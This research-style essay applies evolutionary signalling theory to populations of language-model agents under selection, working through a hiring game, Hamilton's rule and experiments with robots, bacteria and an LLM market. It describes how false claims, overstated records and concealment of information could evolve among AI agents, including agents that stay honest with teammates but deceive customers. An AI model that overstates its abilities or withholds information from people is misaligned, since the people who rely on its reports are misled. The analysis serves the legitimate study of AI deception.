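# What biological signalling theory predicts about deception in evolving AI agents

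## Signals, honesty and deception in an evolving population

Signalling theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies communication between organisms whose interests may differ. Its central puzzle is what keeps signals honest. A begging chick, a roaring stag and a displaying peacock all change what another animal does, and each could gain by exaggerating. If exaggerating always benefited the signaller, receivers would do better to stop responding and the signals would disappear, but they have persisted. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, give the usual expectation that signals at evolutionary equilibrium are reliable on average, meaning that an animal does better by responding to them than by ignoring them.

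An animal can benefit from responding to alarm calls that are mostly false, because fleeing from a false alarm loses it only a few seconds of feeding, while ignoring a true one may get it killed. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) state in *A general signalling theory* that signals need not be honest, even on average, to persist. Biologists have studied what limits deception for fifty years, and for much of that time the most popular answer was Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, the claim that signals are honest because producing them reduces the honest sender's fitness.

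All of this is a theory about evolving populations. It applies to AI agents only so far as they evolve too.

### How a population of AI agents evolves

Evolution by natural selection needs individuals that vary, offspring that inherit the variation, and some variants that leave more copies than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970, and none of them requires DNA. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market that meets these conditions. Its agents are based on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and follows written instructions.

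Each run had twenty agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before any task. Every round, each agent got the same sum with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free but each token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost 1. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

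After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second, where mean output had also dropped from 309 tokens to 160. These changes came from the surviving prompts, which included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" in the first market and "Silence is mandatory" in the second. In eight of the second market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so the population changed through some prompts leaving more copies rather than through agents learning.

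Accuracy fell in the second market because written working was expensive and accuracy was correlated with it (0.82 across agents). Nobody charged for accuracy itself or rewarded error. A population could become less truthful in the same way, as a by-product of selection for something else.

Agents can inherit more than prompts. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes agents that revise their own tools, memory, source code and even parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights). These revisions are heritable if copies of the agent keep them.

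The standard description of what selection then does is the replicator equation. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $f_i$ the average payoff of that strategy, and $\bar{f}$ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}),$$

so a strategy grows more common while it earns more than the average and rarer while it earns less. Copying need not follow this formula exactly. Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, point out that the main stability results hold for any process in which better-earning strategies grow faster than worse-earning ones. They also point out that the equation assumes an effectively infinite population whose members meet at random, and that they know of no general results for finite or structured populations. Twenty agents are a long way from infinity, so chance should count for more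 in experiments than it does on paper.

AI evolution also differs from biological evolution in where its variants come from. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* notes that AI systems can inherit traits they acquired while running, and can improve by design, whereas organisms depend on random mutation. The replicator equation describes how a strategy spreads once it exists, but not how often new strategies arise. If the model that rewrites prompts tends to remove dishonest instructions, lying may stay rarer than payoffs alone would suggest, while a model that finds profitable lies will introduce them sooner. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy still drifted from 38% to 67%. With ten runs the change was not statistically significant, but they could not rule out some bias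 in the rewriting.

Researchers disagree about how soon any of this will happen outside the laboratory. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Maarten Boudry replied that they overstate how close the dangerous ecosystem scenarios are. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite systems that have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, but grant that this is not yet a result of evolution. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), find the breeder/ecosystem distinction useful but want measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need control.

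The breeder scenario is enough for signalling theory to apply. A firm that copies its high-earning agents and drops its low-earning ones is selecting by payoff.

### Senders, receivers, signals and cues

A sender is an agent that produces a signal, and a receiver is an agent that responds to it. Számadó and colleagues use "signal" to mean a behaviour or structure whose function is to alter what receivers do, to the sender's benefit. A cue informs receivers by accident. For example, a mosquito can find a sleeping person by the carbon dioxide in their breath, but exhaling did not evolve to inform mosquitoes.

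A cue can become a signal. Suppose an agent happens to reply slowly when it is working carefully, so customers can infer care from the delay. The delay is then a cue. If customers begin to prefer slow agents, prompts that cause delay will spread because of their effect on customers, and the delay becomes a signal. An agent that does no careful work can also send this signal.

Reliability is how well a signal predicts the state that receivers take it to indicate. Searcy and Nowicki also require that receivers benefit from knowing about that state, so even a signal that predicts a state perfectly doesn't meet their definition if receivers gain nothing from knowing it.

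### Deception without intent

In a pine and oak forest in central Mexico, males of the firefly *Photinus palaciosi* fly at night and flash, and females of their species answer with a glow from low plants. Females of a larger species, *Photuris lugubris*, also answer, and they eat the males that come. The males provide nutrients and, in such predators, defensive steroids that the predators cannot make themselves. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of hunting females from the summer of 2023. The researchers did not mark the insects, so they probably counted some females more than once. The more signals a female exchanged with males, the more males came within striking distance, but only nine of the observations ended in a capture. Males often hovered within a metre for minutes, trading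 flashes without coming closer, which they do not do with females of their own species.

The predator's signal is deceptive in a functional sense, which doesn't require the predator to have a theory of what the male believes. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) borrows a definition from Searcy and Nowicki that fits this case. A signal is deceptive if a receiver registers something, Y, from a sender; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and X is not the case. Here Y is the glow, X is that a receptive female of the male's own species is present, and the response is to approach.

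Lying in the ordinary sense also requires the sender to have beliefs and intentions. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) give the traditional definition of lying as saying something you believe to be false because you intend the listener to believe it. Whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions is controversial, so *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a functional account, and notes that researchers studying animal behaviour faced the same problem.

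Functional definitions of deception differ on whether the receiver must be harmed, and this matters for evolution. Kenton and colleagues do not require harm, so they count a white lie as deception. They also count withholding a signal. Számadó and colleagues require that the response favour the sender and be detrimental to the receiver. This stricter definition is more useful here because harm creates selection pressure on receivers, which a white lie does not. Receivers that respond to a harmful false signal do worse than those that do not.

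A language model may invent a reference to a paper that does not exist, and a reader may believe it. If the model gains nothing from the reader's response, Kenton and colleagues call this an error. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, describe an intermediate case, in which an error happens to please the user. They propose three criteria for distinguishing deception from such accidents: the false signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender rises; it recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time; and it demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does.

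In an evolving population, the intermediate case does not last long. A clumsy phrase in a prompt might make an agent overstate its record. If the overstatement wins work and the winners are copied, the phrase will become more common over the following generations. The overstatement then meets all three conditions, even though no agent or programmer ever meant to mislead anyone.

Deception requires the sender to benefit through the receiver's response. Pilgrim and colleagues' silent calculators sent in wrong answers nine times out of ten and still prospered, because the market paid for any answer, right or wrong, and they saved tokens. Their work was bad but not deceptive, since they didn't benefit from anyone believing the answers.

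Conversely, a fabrication may be a lie in the traditional sense, but it is not functional deception until a receiver acts on it. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts. When explicitly allowed to deceive, GPT-5 put more deception into its bids (the study's measure of density rose from 0.64 to 0.78), but win rates stayed below 0.12.

The functional sense of deception leaves out differences between kinds of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a scale that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. It runs from passive deception, such as camouflage, which the animal cannot switch off, through conditioned deception to the tactical deception seen in primates and crows. Someone who wants to catch a model that reasons its way to failing a test on purpose cares about the tactical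 end. But selection works on every kind in the same way, because it acts on the payoff.

### Conflict of interest and settled states

A sender and a receiver have a conflict of interest when the response that is best for one is not best for the other. The hunting firefly needs the male to approach, while he would do best to leave. A real female and a male of her species mostly want the same thing. The male sees a similar glow in both cases. Receivers usually face this difficulty because they have a conflict with only some senders and cannot tell which.

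To say where such a population will settle, biologists use the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Write $u(s, s')$ for the payoff of strategy $s$ against strategy $s'$. Huttegger and Zollman state the two conditions that a stable strategy $s^*$ must meet against every alternative $s$:

1. $u(s^*, s^*) \geq u(s, s^*)$
2. if these are equal, then $u(s^*, s) > u(s, s)$

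Because a rare mutant meets incumbents nearly all the time, the first condition is that it must not do better against them than they do against each other. If it does equally well, the second condition requires incumbents to do better against the mutant than mutants do against each other. When the two players have different roles, as sender and receiver do, both conditions reduce to the requirement that each side's strategy be the single best reply to the other's.

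Signalling games can settle into three kinds of equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, different types of sender signal differently, so a receiver can infer a sender's type from its signal. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal or all stay silent, so receivers learn nothing about a sender's type. In a hybrid equilibrium, some low-type senders imitate the high type and receivers believe only some of the signals, so the signal is informative but not trustworthy.

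Only the separating state can be an ESS in the game that Huttegger and Zollman analyse. When nobody signals, receivers never use their policy for responding to signals, so mutants with a different policy do just as well and selection does not remove them. The population can still remain near such a state, which is why Huttegger and Zollman warn against looking only for ESSs.

### The hiring game

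A small hiring game with fixed numbers illustrates these ideas. Senders look for work and receivers hire. A share $p = 0.4$ of the senders can do the job, and the remaining 0.6 cannot. Any sender may claim to be capable. The receiver sees the claim but not the sender's capability, and either hires or refuses those who make the claim.

A hired sender gains $V = 1$, capable or not. The receiver gains $G = 1$ from a capable hire and loses $L = 2$ from an incapable one. If the receiver doesn't hire, both get 0. Making a claim subtracts $c_H$ from a capable sender's payoff and $c_L$ from an incapable sender's, whether or not the receiver believes it, so $c_L$ is the cost of lying.

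| | Receiver hires | Receiver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Capable sender claims | sender $1 - c_H$, receiver $1$ | sender $-c_H$, receiver $0$ |
| Incapable sender claims | sender $1 - c_L$, receiver $-2$ | sender $-c_L$, receiver $0$ |
| Sender makes no claim | (no hire) | sender $0$, receiver $0$ |

Two quantities evolve: the share $\alpha$ of incapable senders who claim to be capable, and the share $\beta$ of claims that receivers accept. An honest population with trusting receivers has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. The share of capable senders stays at 0.4 because agents inherit a rule about what to claim and whom to believe, but not capability. This simplification separates honesty from skill, though a real market would also select for agents that can do the work.

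A receiver that has no information and hires every sender gains $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ per sender from the capable and loses $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ from the incapable, a net loss of 0.8. Refusing everyone earns 0, so an uninformed receiver does better to refuse everyone than to hire everyone. If only capable senders claimed to be capable, and the receiver hired exactly those, it would earn 0.4 per sender. Honest claims therefore benefit both the receiver and the capable senders, who would otherwise find no work.

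Now suppose claims are free, with $c_H = c_L = 0$, and start from the honest population. An incapable sender earns 0 if it makes no claim and 1 if it claims and gets hired. A rare liar thus does better than the honest senders of its own type, so the first condition for stability fails and $\alpha$ rises. If $\alpha$ reaches 1, every sender claims and only 40% of claims are true, the same rate as hiring at random. A receiver that still accepts every claim again loses 0.8 per sender. Receivers that refuse everyone now do better and spread, so neither capable senders nor liars get hired.

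## Shared interests, relatedness and the level of selection

Free claims fail in the hiring game because an incapable sender gains 1 from being hired, while the receiver loses 2. Suppose instead that receivers pay by results, so that an incapable sender loses 0.5 if hired. It then does better to stay silent and earn 0 than to claim to be capable, even though claims are still free. Receivers therefore do best to believe every claim. The honest population is stable because sender and receiver want the same response to each type of sender.

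Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that nobody can verify and that senders lose nothing by making. When senders are simply capable or incapable, cheap talk is either completely honest or completely unreliable, because if incapable senders benefit even slightly from being hired, they all gain by claiming to be capable. When ability varies on a finer scale, reliability can fall gradually.

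### How reliability falls as interests diverge

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed a sender who observes a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. It showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several intervals contains the number. Under further assumptions, the best such equilibrium becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

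A small example shows why. Let a sender's skill $m$ lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The receiver wants to assign work of difficulty $m$, but the sender wants harder, better-paid work of difficulty $m + b$, and each loses the square of the distance from what it wants. Exact reports are not stable, because senders would exaggerate. But suppose that senders say "low" if their skill is below some boundary $x$ and "high" if it is above. The receiver then does best to assign the average skill of each group, $x/2$ or $(1+x)/2$. Senders have no reason to deviate if the one exactly at the boundary likes both assignments equally, so its preferred difficulty must lie midway between them:

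$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With $b = 0.1$ the boundary is at 0.3, so "high" covers 70% of senders and the receiver learns little from it. At $b = 0.25$ the boundary reaches 0, so everyone says "high" and the population is pooling. Smaller conflicts allow finer reports, with up to three intervals at $b = 0.05$ and five at $b = 0.02$. The reports at these equilibria are vague rather than false, because receivers know which senders use each word.

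Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, looked for the same pattern in a much wider range of games. Each game had three equally likely states, three free signals and three acts, with random payoffs from 0 to 99. They scored common interest from 0 (sender and receiver ranked the acts in opposite order in every state) to 1 (their rankings were identical). They then searched 1,500 games at each level of common interest for a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which the receiver's acts depended on the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. It stayed below 100% even when the rankings were identical, because in about one game in nine the same act was best in every state and the receiver needed no information.

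A few games had informative equilibria even at zero common interest. In one state of a game that Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed, each side gets 6 from its favourite act and 5 from a compromise. The receiver accepts the compromise because the sender sometimes sends the same signal in another state, where the receiver's favourite act from the first state would earn it nothing. This equilibrium depends on both sides randomising, and the receiver can drift away from it without lowering its payoff. It is therefore not evolutionarily stable, so a population might reach it, but selection would not keep the population there.

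### The relatedness condition

Sender and receiver can also have a common interest because they may carry copies of the same heritable strategy. If that strategy makes its carriers lie, harm to a victim that also carries it is a loss to the strategy too.

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 how much this matters. In the form that Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, give it, a behaviour spreads when $rb - c > 0$, where $c$ is its cost to the individual that performs it, $b$ its benefit to the recipient, and $r$ their relatedness. In the hiring game, an incapable sender that stays silent gives up $V - c_L$ and spares a trusting receiver the loss $L$. Honesty therefore spreads if $rL > V - c_L$, and lying spreads if

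$$V - c_L > rL.$$

The condition also follows directly from the game. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of agents carry a rule to claim whether or not they are capable, while the rest claim only if they are capable. All receivers believe claims, and every agent sends as often as it receives. A receiver shares the sender's rule by descent with probability $r$, and is otherwise a random member of the population.

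As an incapable sender, a liar earns $V - c_L$ more than an honest agent. But liars also meet more liars. The chance that an incapable sender lies to a receiver is $r + (1-r)\alpha$ if the receiver carries the lying rule and $(1-r)\alpha$ if it carries the honest one. The difference is $r$, and each lie costs $L$. Since 60% of senders are incapable, liars out-earn honest agents by

$$0.6\,(V - c_L - rL)$$

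per pair of turns, one as sender and one as receiver. The share of liars has cancelled out, so lying pays or fails to pay regardless of how common it is, as long as receivers go on believing.

If $V = 1$, $L = 2$ and the sender loses nothing by making a claim, selection stops favouring lies at $r = 0.5$, the relatedness of full siblings in most animals. If the liar lost 0.4 by making a false claim, the threshold would fall to $r = 0.3$. Relatedness cannot stop every lie, however. If the receiver lost only 0.8 from a bad hire and the liar again lost nothing by lying, selection would favour lies at any $r$ up to 1. The sender would gain more than the receiver lost, so even clones would have a higher combined payoff with the lie than without it.

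Hamilton's rule assumes weak selection and additive costs and benefits. Waibel and colleagues tested it in foraging robots, where neither assumption necessarily holds. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes experiments in which robots could push small tokens to a nest alone or cooperate to move tokens too heavy for one robot. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens for themselves, while related robots cooperated on the large ones at their own expense. The results fitted the rule quantitatively.

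### When relatives compete with each other

The derivation assumes that agents compete with the whole population for places in the next generation. Under this assumption, a receiver that loses 2 to a lie falls behind thousands of unrelated agents, so the strategy it shares with the liar leaves fewer copies.

Suppose instead that a firm runs many teams of agents and replaces each team's low earners with copies of the same team's high earners. If an honest sender spares a related receiver a loss of 2, the receiver becomes more likely to survive, but only by displacing another member of the team. That member is just as likely to be the sender's relative, so the honest strategy gains nothing. Selection for honesty depends on how much more closely the sender is related to the receiver than to the receiver's competitors. When all competition is within the team, that difference is zero, and selection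 favours lying at any level of relatedness.

The same problem arises when offspring stay close to their parents. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) cites theoretical work by Peter Taylor from 1992, in which staying close makes relatives interact more often but also makes competition more local, and the two effects cancel. Putting copies side by side is therefore not enough to produce honesty, since it also matters where their replacements come from.

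### Four ways to breed a robot colony

Robots provide the most direct test, because an experimenter can set both relatedness and the unit of selection. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) simulated 100 colonies of ten wheeled robots over 500 generations. Each robot foraged in a square arena, three metres across, with a food source and a poison source. Both shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

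The robots could also emit blue light that others could see. There was no direct penalty for emitting light, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could be pushed away. A simple neural network controlled each robot's movement and light, and the network's 30 connection strengths formed the robot's genome. These strengths were random at first, so blue light had no initial meaning to the robots.

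Floreano and colleagues crossed two levels of relatedness with two levels of selection. Each colony consisted of either ten clones ($r = 1$) or ten robots assigned at random ($r = 0$). The parents of the next generation were either the best 200 of all 1,000 robots or all the robots from the best 20 colonies. Under both schemes, competition extended across the population, as the relatedness condition requires. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times with the lights enabled and 20 times with them disabled.

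The robots' lights raised performance by 7.1% to 16.7% in three of the four treatments, according to Mitri's thesis. When colonies of clones competed as units, they evolved two different codes. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light. The food code worked better, but no population with a well-established poison code switched to it in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would no longer have shared a code with the others. Populations can therefore keep using a less effective code even when their signals are honest.

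In the remaining treatment, with unrelated robots and individual selection, lights reduced performance by 4.7% compared with colonies without lights. The robots tended to light up far from the food in every run, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues called this signalling a deceptive strategy that had evolved to draw competitors away.

This fits the relatedness condition at both extremes. The two intermediate treatments also show that high relatedness and colony-level selection can each support honest signals without the other. The hiring game shows why colony-level selection can do so among strangers. If whole teams survive or disappear according to their total earnings, a false claim between teammates adds $V - c_L$ to the team's total and subtracts $L$, a net loss of 1 when claims are free. A team of honest strangers therefore outcompetes a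 team of lying strangers. But signalling was weaker with only one of the two factors. Among populations with the poison code, clones under colony selection lit up 82.3% of the time when they detected poison, against 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection.

### Concealment instead of false signals

Oddly, robots kept approaching a light that others used to mislead them. To find out why, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) re-examined the treatment with unrelated robots and individual selection in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*.

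The researchers first made robots emit light at random, half of the time. Once the robots had evolved to find the food and stay there, their combined light made that area bluer than the rest of the arena, and robots evolved to approach blue light. The light was a cue, because it had not evolved for its effect on other robots. The researchers then let the lighting rule evolve too. The light's information about the food's location rose to 0.12 by generation 16, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It then dropped, because robots that lit up at the food attracted competitors and left fewer offspring. From generation 53 on, robots lit up less near the food than near the poison.

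Mitri's thesis therefore revises the earlier conclusion: the robots had evolved to conceal the food rather than to deceive each other. Deception makes receivers respond in a way that harms them, whereas concealment only deprives them of something useful. Light far from the food could still have misled some robots, but on average blue light remained weakly associated with food, so approaching it was still worthwhile.

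The thesis attributes the performance loss to a small minority of robots with an extreme response to blue light. These robots, 2.3% of the total, scored 0.01 on average. Robots with the best-performing response scored 0.29, and the remaining robots' scores did not differ significantly from that. But the minority can't explain the whole loss, because if all the other robots had scored 0.29, it would have lowered the average by only about 2%, less than half of the observed loss.

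The information carried by the robots' light never fell to zero, even after 500 generations. When light is informative, robots respond strongly to it, and lighting up at the food puts a robot at a large disadvantage. As more robots stop lighting up there, the light carries less information, responses weaken, and the disadvantage shrinks. Selection against revealing the food therefore fades before it eliminates the behaviour, while mutation keeps producing robots that reveal it. Mitri and colleagues did find stronger selection against lighting up at the food when robots responded more strongly to light, but the average correlation was only 0.13 and it was significant in 11 of 20 runs. When they cut mutation and recombination a hundredfold, robots lit up a third less often near the food, but the information content did not change because the robots also foraged better and crowded around the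 food more densely.

Weak selection left a very mixed population. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light. An observer who examined a few of these robots could have reported that they never signalled near food, usually did, or anything in between.

Economists have long modelled withholding and lying separately. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of direct communication into those in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie, and those of cheap talk, in which they can lie freely. In an evolving population, agents may be able to do both, and the payoffs determine which spreads. In the hiring game, a capable sender gains nothing by staying silent, because receivers hire only agents that claim to be capable. Suppose instead that an agent finds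 a client with more work than the agent can handle now but less than it will want later. Telling other agents would attract rivals, and the agent can keep them away just by saying nothing. A test that counts only false statements would miss this withholding and rate a population of such agents as perfectly honest.

### Measuring reliability at five levels of relatedness

The first robot experiment compared only clones and unrelated robots. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested five levels of relatedness: 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1. Each group had eight robots, with room for six at the food. The researchers selected the best 20% of individuals across the population and ran 30 populations at each level for 500 generations.

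They needed a measure of reliability that did not depend on knowing the code in advance, so they took it from the receiver's camera. Whenever a robot saw blue light but had not yet reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from most to least blue. They then computed $w_q$, the share of these moments in which the food lay in the quarter with rank $q$. If light and food are unrelated, each share is 0.25. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the shares are spread, and the reliability index $R$ measures how far it falls below its maximum:

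$$H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} w_q \ln w_q, \qquad R = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}, \qquad H_{\max} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The index $R$ measures how predictable the relation between signal and food is, whichever way the relation runs, and it is high only when the relation is strong. If the food lies in the bluest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, $H$ is about 0.94 and $R$ is only 0.32. $R$ also reaches its maximum if the food is always in the least blue quarter, because receivers can learn to move away from the light.

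Reliability and performance both rose with relatedness (correlations of 0.58 and 0.64 across populations), though performance did not improve between $r = 0.75$ and $r = 1$. To check that signalling was responsible, Mitri and colleagues repeated the experiment with robots that could emit blue light but not see it. Relatedness no longer had a significant effect on the performance of these robots.

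The blind robots also provide a baseline for reliability. Their lights had no effect on other robots, so selection did not make the signals either helpful or misleading, but the lights still indicated where the food was to some extent because the robots gathered there. Unrelated robots that could see had signals *less* reliable than this baseline, so selection had removed information that would otherwise have been present by accident. Without the blind control, their low reliability could have been mistaken for a failure to evolve any communication at all.

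Even clones fell well short of perfect reliability. Mitri's thesis gives them an average $R$ of 0.36 in an earlier version of the experiment with 20 runs per level. Reliability also did not appear at a single threshold, as honesty does in the hiring game. That game has one kind of lie, which carries a fixed loss, whereas the loss from revealing food depends on how crowded the food is and how many robots are watching.

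Biologists who cannot measure the reliability of signals in the field often count signals instead, and the experiment also tested this shortcut. How often the robots signalled had no significant correlation with relatedness. Populations that signalled more performed better when $r$ was 1 (a correlation of 0.88) and worse when it was 0 (−0.49), with no significant relation in between. More reliable signalling went with better performance at every level of relatedness above 0. When Mitri and colleagues imposed a small penalty for each moment a robot emitted light, frequency became a somewhat better guide, but more signalling still went with worse performance at low relatedness.

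The amount of signalling can be a misleading measure of honesty. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives. Biologists read both as signs of honesty. Relatedness reduces begging because a begging chick takes food from its nestmates, but it increases alarm calls because they mostly benefit others. Similarly, if AI agents make fewer claims, they could be lying less or concealing more.

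### Evidence from bacteria and birds

Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, ran a comparable experiment on a living species. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases signal molecules that prompt neighbouring cells to make enzymes, which digest food for all nearby cells. The researchers founded each culture with one, two or ten colonies from the previous round, which made relatedness high, intermediate or low. After every round they pooled the cultures and drew the next founders from the mixture, so competition was again population-wide.

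After about 120 generations, signalling and enzyme production had risen at high relatedness, stayed about the same at intermediate relatedness and fallen at low relatedness. This supports the general prediction but contradicts a more specific one, from a model by Brown and Johnstone that *Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria* describes. In that model, close relatives signal little, in a "conspiratorial whisper", and signalling first rises and then falls as relatedness declines. It rises because cells signal heavily to make others work harder.

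Popat and colleagues showed that such coercion could have been advantageous. When they added extra signal, a mutant that made no enzymes did even better against normal cells. Yet coercion did not evolve. They suggest that cells that respond less to the signal also produce less of it, which makes the coercive combination of strong signalling and weak response hard to evolve. At low relatedness, the populations instead evolved to signal less and respond less. Low relatedness creates an opportunity for deception, but what evolves also depends on which variants can arise.

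The evidence from birds is weaker. There is good evidence that conflict makes begging less honest, but not that relatedness to future siblings makes it more honest. Caro and colleagues (2016) compared species and concluded that chicks beg more honestly when their parents are likely to produce full siblings later. Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals in birds*, objected that the comparison treated divorce as a loss of relatives, although the half-siblings that two divorced parents produce can together share as many genes with a chick as full siblings would. When they reanalysed the same 63 species without divorce, the effect disappeared. They accept the comparison's other result, that begging becomes less honest as competition between siblings increases.

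### Relatedness among copies of one model

Agents that run on the same language model have identical weights, but treating them as clones with $r = 1$ would be a mistake if selection acts on something other than the weights. Popat and colleagues faced the same issue because all their bacteria descended from a single cell. They point out that relatedness can then vary only where mutation has created differences, and that this relatedness is what matters for the spread of new mutations.

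The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market differed only in their prompts. Shared weights influence how honest such agents are initially, but selection among prompts cannot change the weights. If each agent traded with random partners, a prompt that told it to lie would mostly harm agents without that prompt, and $r$ would be about 0. If firms also selected among fine-tuned versions of the weights, one would have to calculate relatedness separately for those versions.

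Common ancestry does not guarantee high relatedness either. Most of Pilgrim and colleagues' runs in the market that charged for tokens ended with a population descended from one founder. But $r$ measures how much more likely *than chance* the receiver is to carry the sender's strategy, and when everyone carries it, the receiver is no more likely than chance to do so. Suppose rewriting then adds a dishonest instruction to one agent's prompt. Its partners still have the old version, so the new instruction benefits when the agent lies to them and is not harmed by their losses.

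Relatedness is high only if new variants meet copies of themselves. An operator creates this condition by rewriting a prompt once, filling a whole team with copies of the result, and letting team members deal mainly with each other. Mixed teams give intermediate values. Mitri and colleagues defined relatedness as the probability that a receiver is the sender's clone. The table below applies their group compositions to the hiring game for teams of eight. Its last column shows $V - rL$, the net effect of a free lie on the strategy that produces it.

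| Copies of each prompt in a team of eight | Relatedness $r$ | Net effect of a free lie |
|---|---|---|
| Eight different prompts | 0 | +1.00 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 0.54 | −0.07 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Eight copies of one prompt | 1 | −1.00 |

Six copies in a team of eight are just enough to make lying unprofitable. Rewarding each team for its total earnings and copying whole teams would have the same effect, even if no teammates were copies of each other. Neither arrangement protects outsiders. A lie to a customer or a rival team harms no relative or teammate, so its benefit is still 1, and selection can favour agents that are honest with each other but deceive outsiders. The robots could not have shown this pattern, because they had no receivers outside their own group and could not single out individuals.

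### The prediction

When claims are costless, receivers believe them and agents compete across the whole population, false claims should spread if relatedness $r$ is below $V/L$ and disappear if it is above. This threshold is 0.5 in the hiring game, and a cost of lying $c_L$ lowers it to $(V - c_L)/L$. Selection on team earnings should suppress lies between teammates even at $r = 0$, if those lies reduce the team's total earnings. Replacing agents only from within their own team should remove the benefit of relatedness. When unrelated agents hold information that would help their competitors, selection should favour withholding it, though some agents should continue to reveal it because hardly anyone still pays attention.

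## The price of signalling and the cost of lying

Relatedness protects few receivers, because most customers, rivals and mates are not close relatives of the sender. The hiring game separates the cost of a claim to a capable sender ($c_H$) from its cost to an incapable one ($c_L$), which is the cost of lying. Honesty between strangers requires a high $c_L$ but not a high $c_H$. The handicap principle misses this distinction when it attributes such honesty to the expense of signalling.

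### The handicap argument

Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, wanted to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train, which seem to make survival harder. He suggested that an ornament is useful to females because it tests the male. A male that has stayed alive despite a long train has passed a harder test than a male with a short one, so a female that picks him gets a mate of proven quality. Zahavi later extended the principle to all signals. The general argument runs as follows:

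1. Receivers would benefit from knowing a sender's quality, but they cannot see it.
2. Senders of every quality benefit if receivers think highly of them.
3. If a signal of high quality were free, poor senders would copy it and receivers would stop responding.
4. A signal that receivers go on trusting must therefore cost poor senders more than it is worth to them.
5. Honest signals are therefore costly to the senders that use them honestly, and this cost is what makes them honest.

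The conclusion does not follow, because a signal can be too expensive for poor senders and still cost good senders nothing.

Zahavi argued that waste is convincing because a sender that can waste resources must have plenty. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a critical history of the idea, describes how poorly it was first received. Richard Dawkins objected that by the same logic males should evolve to have only one leg and one eye. Three early mathematical models did not support Zahavi's first version of the idea. One difficulty was that a choosy female's offspring inherit the burden of the ornament along with their father's quality.

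In 1977 Zahavi proposed a different version, in which males adjust their ornaments to their condition. Penn and Számadó accept this version but point out that it doesn't require waste, because each male invests the amount that benefits him most.

### Spence's job market

The economist Michael Spence had published a similar model in 1973. In it, employers cannot see an applicant's ability, but they can see education, and they pay educated applicants more. Able applicants need less money, time and effort to get an education than less able ones do. As a result, only able applicants study, and education becomes a reliable signal of ability even if it teaches nothing useful for the job.

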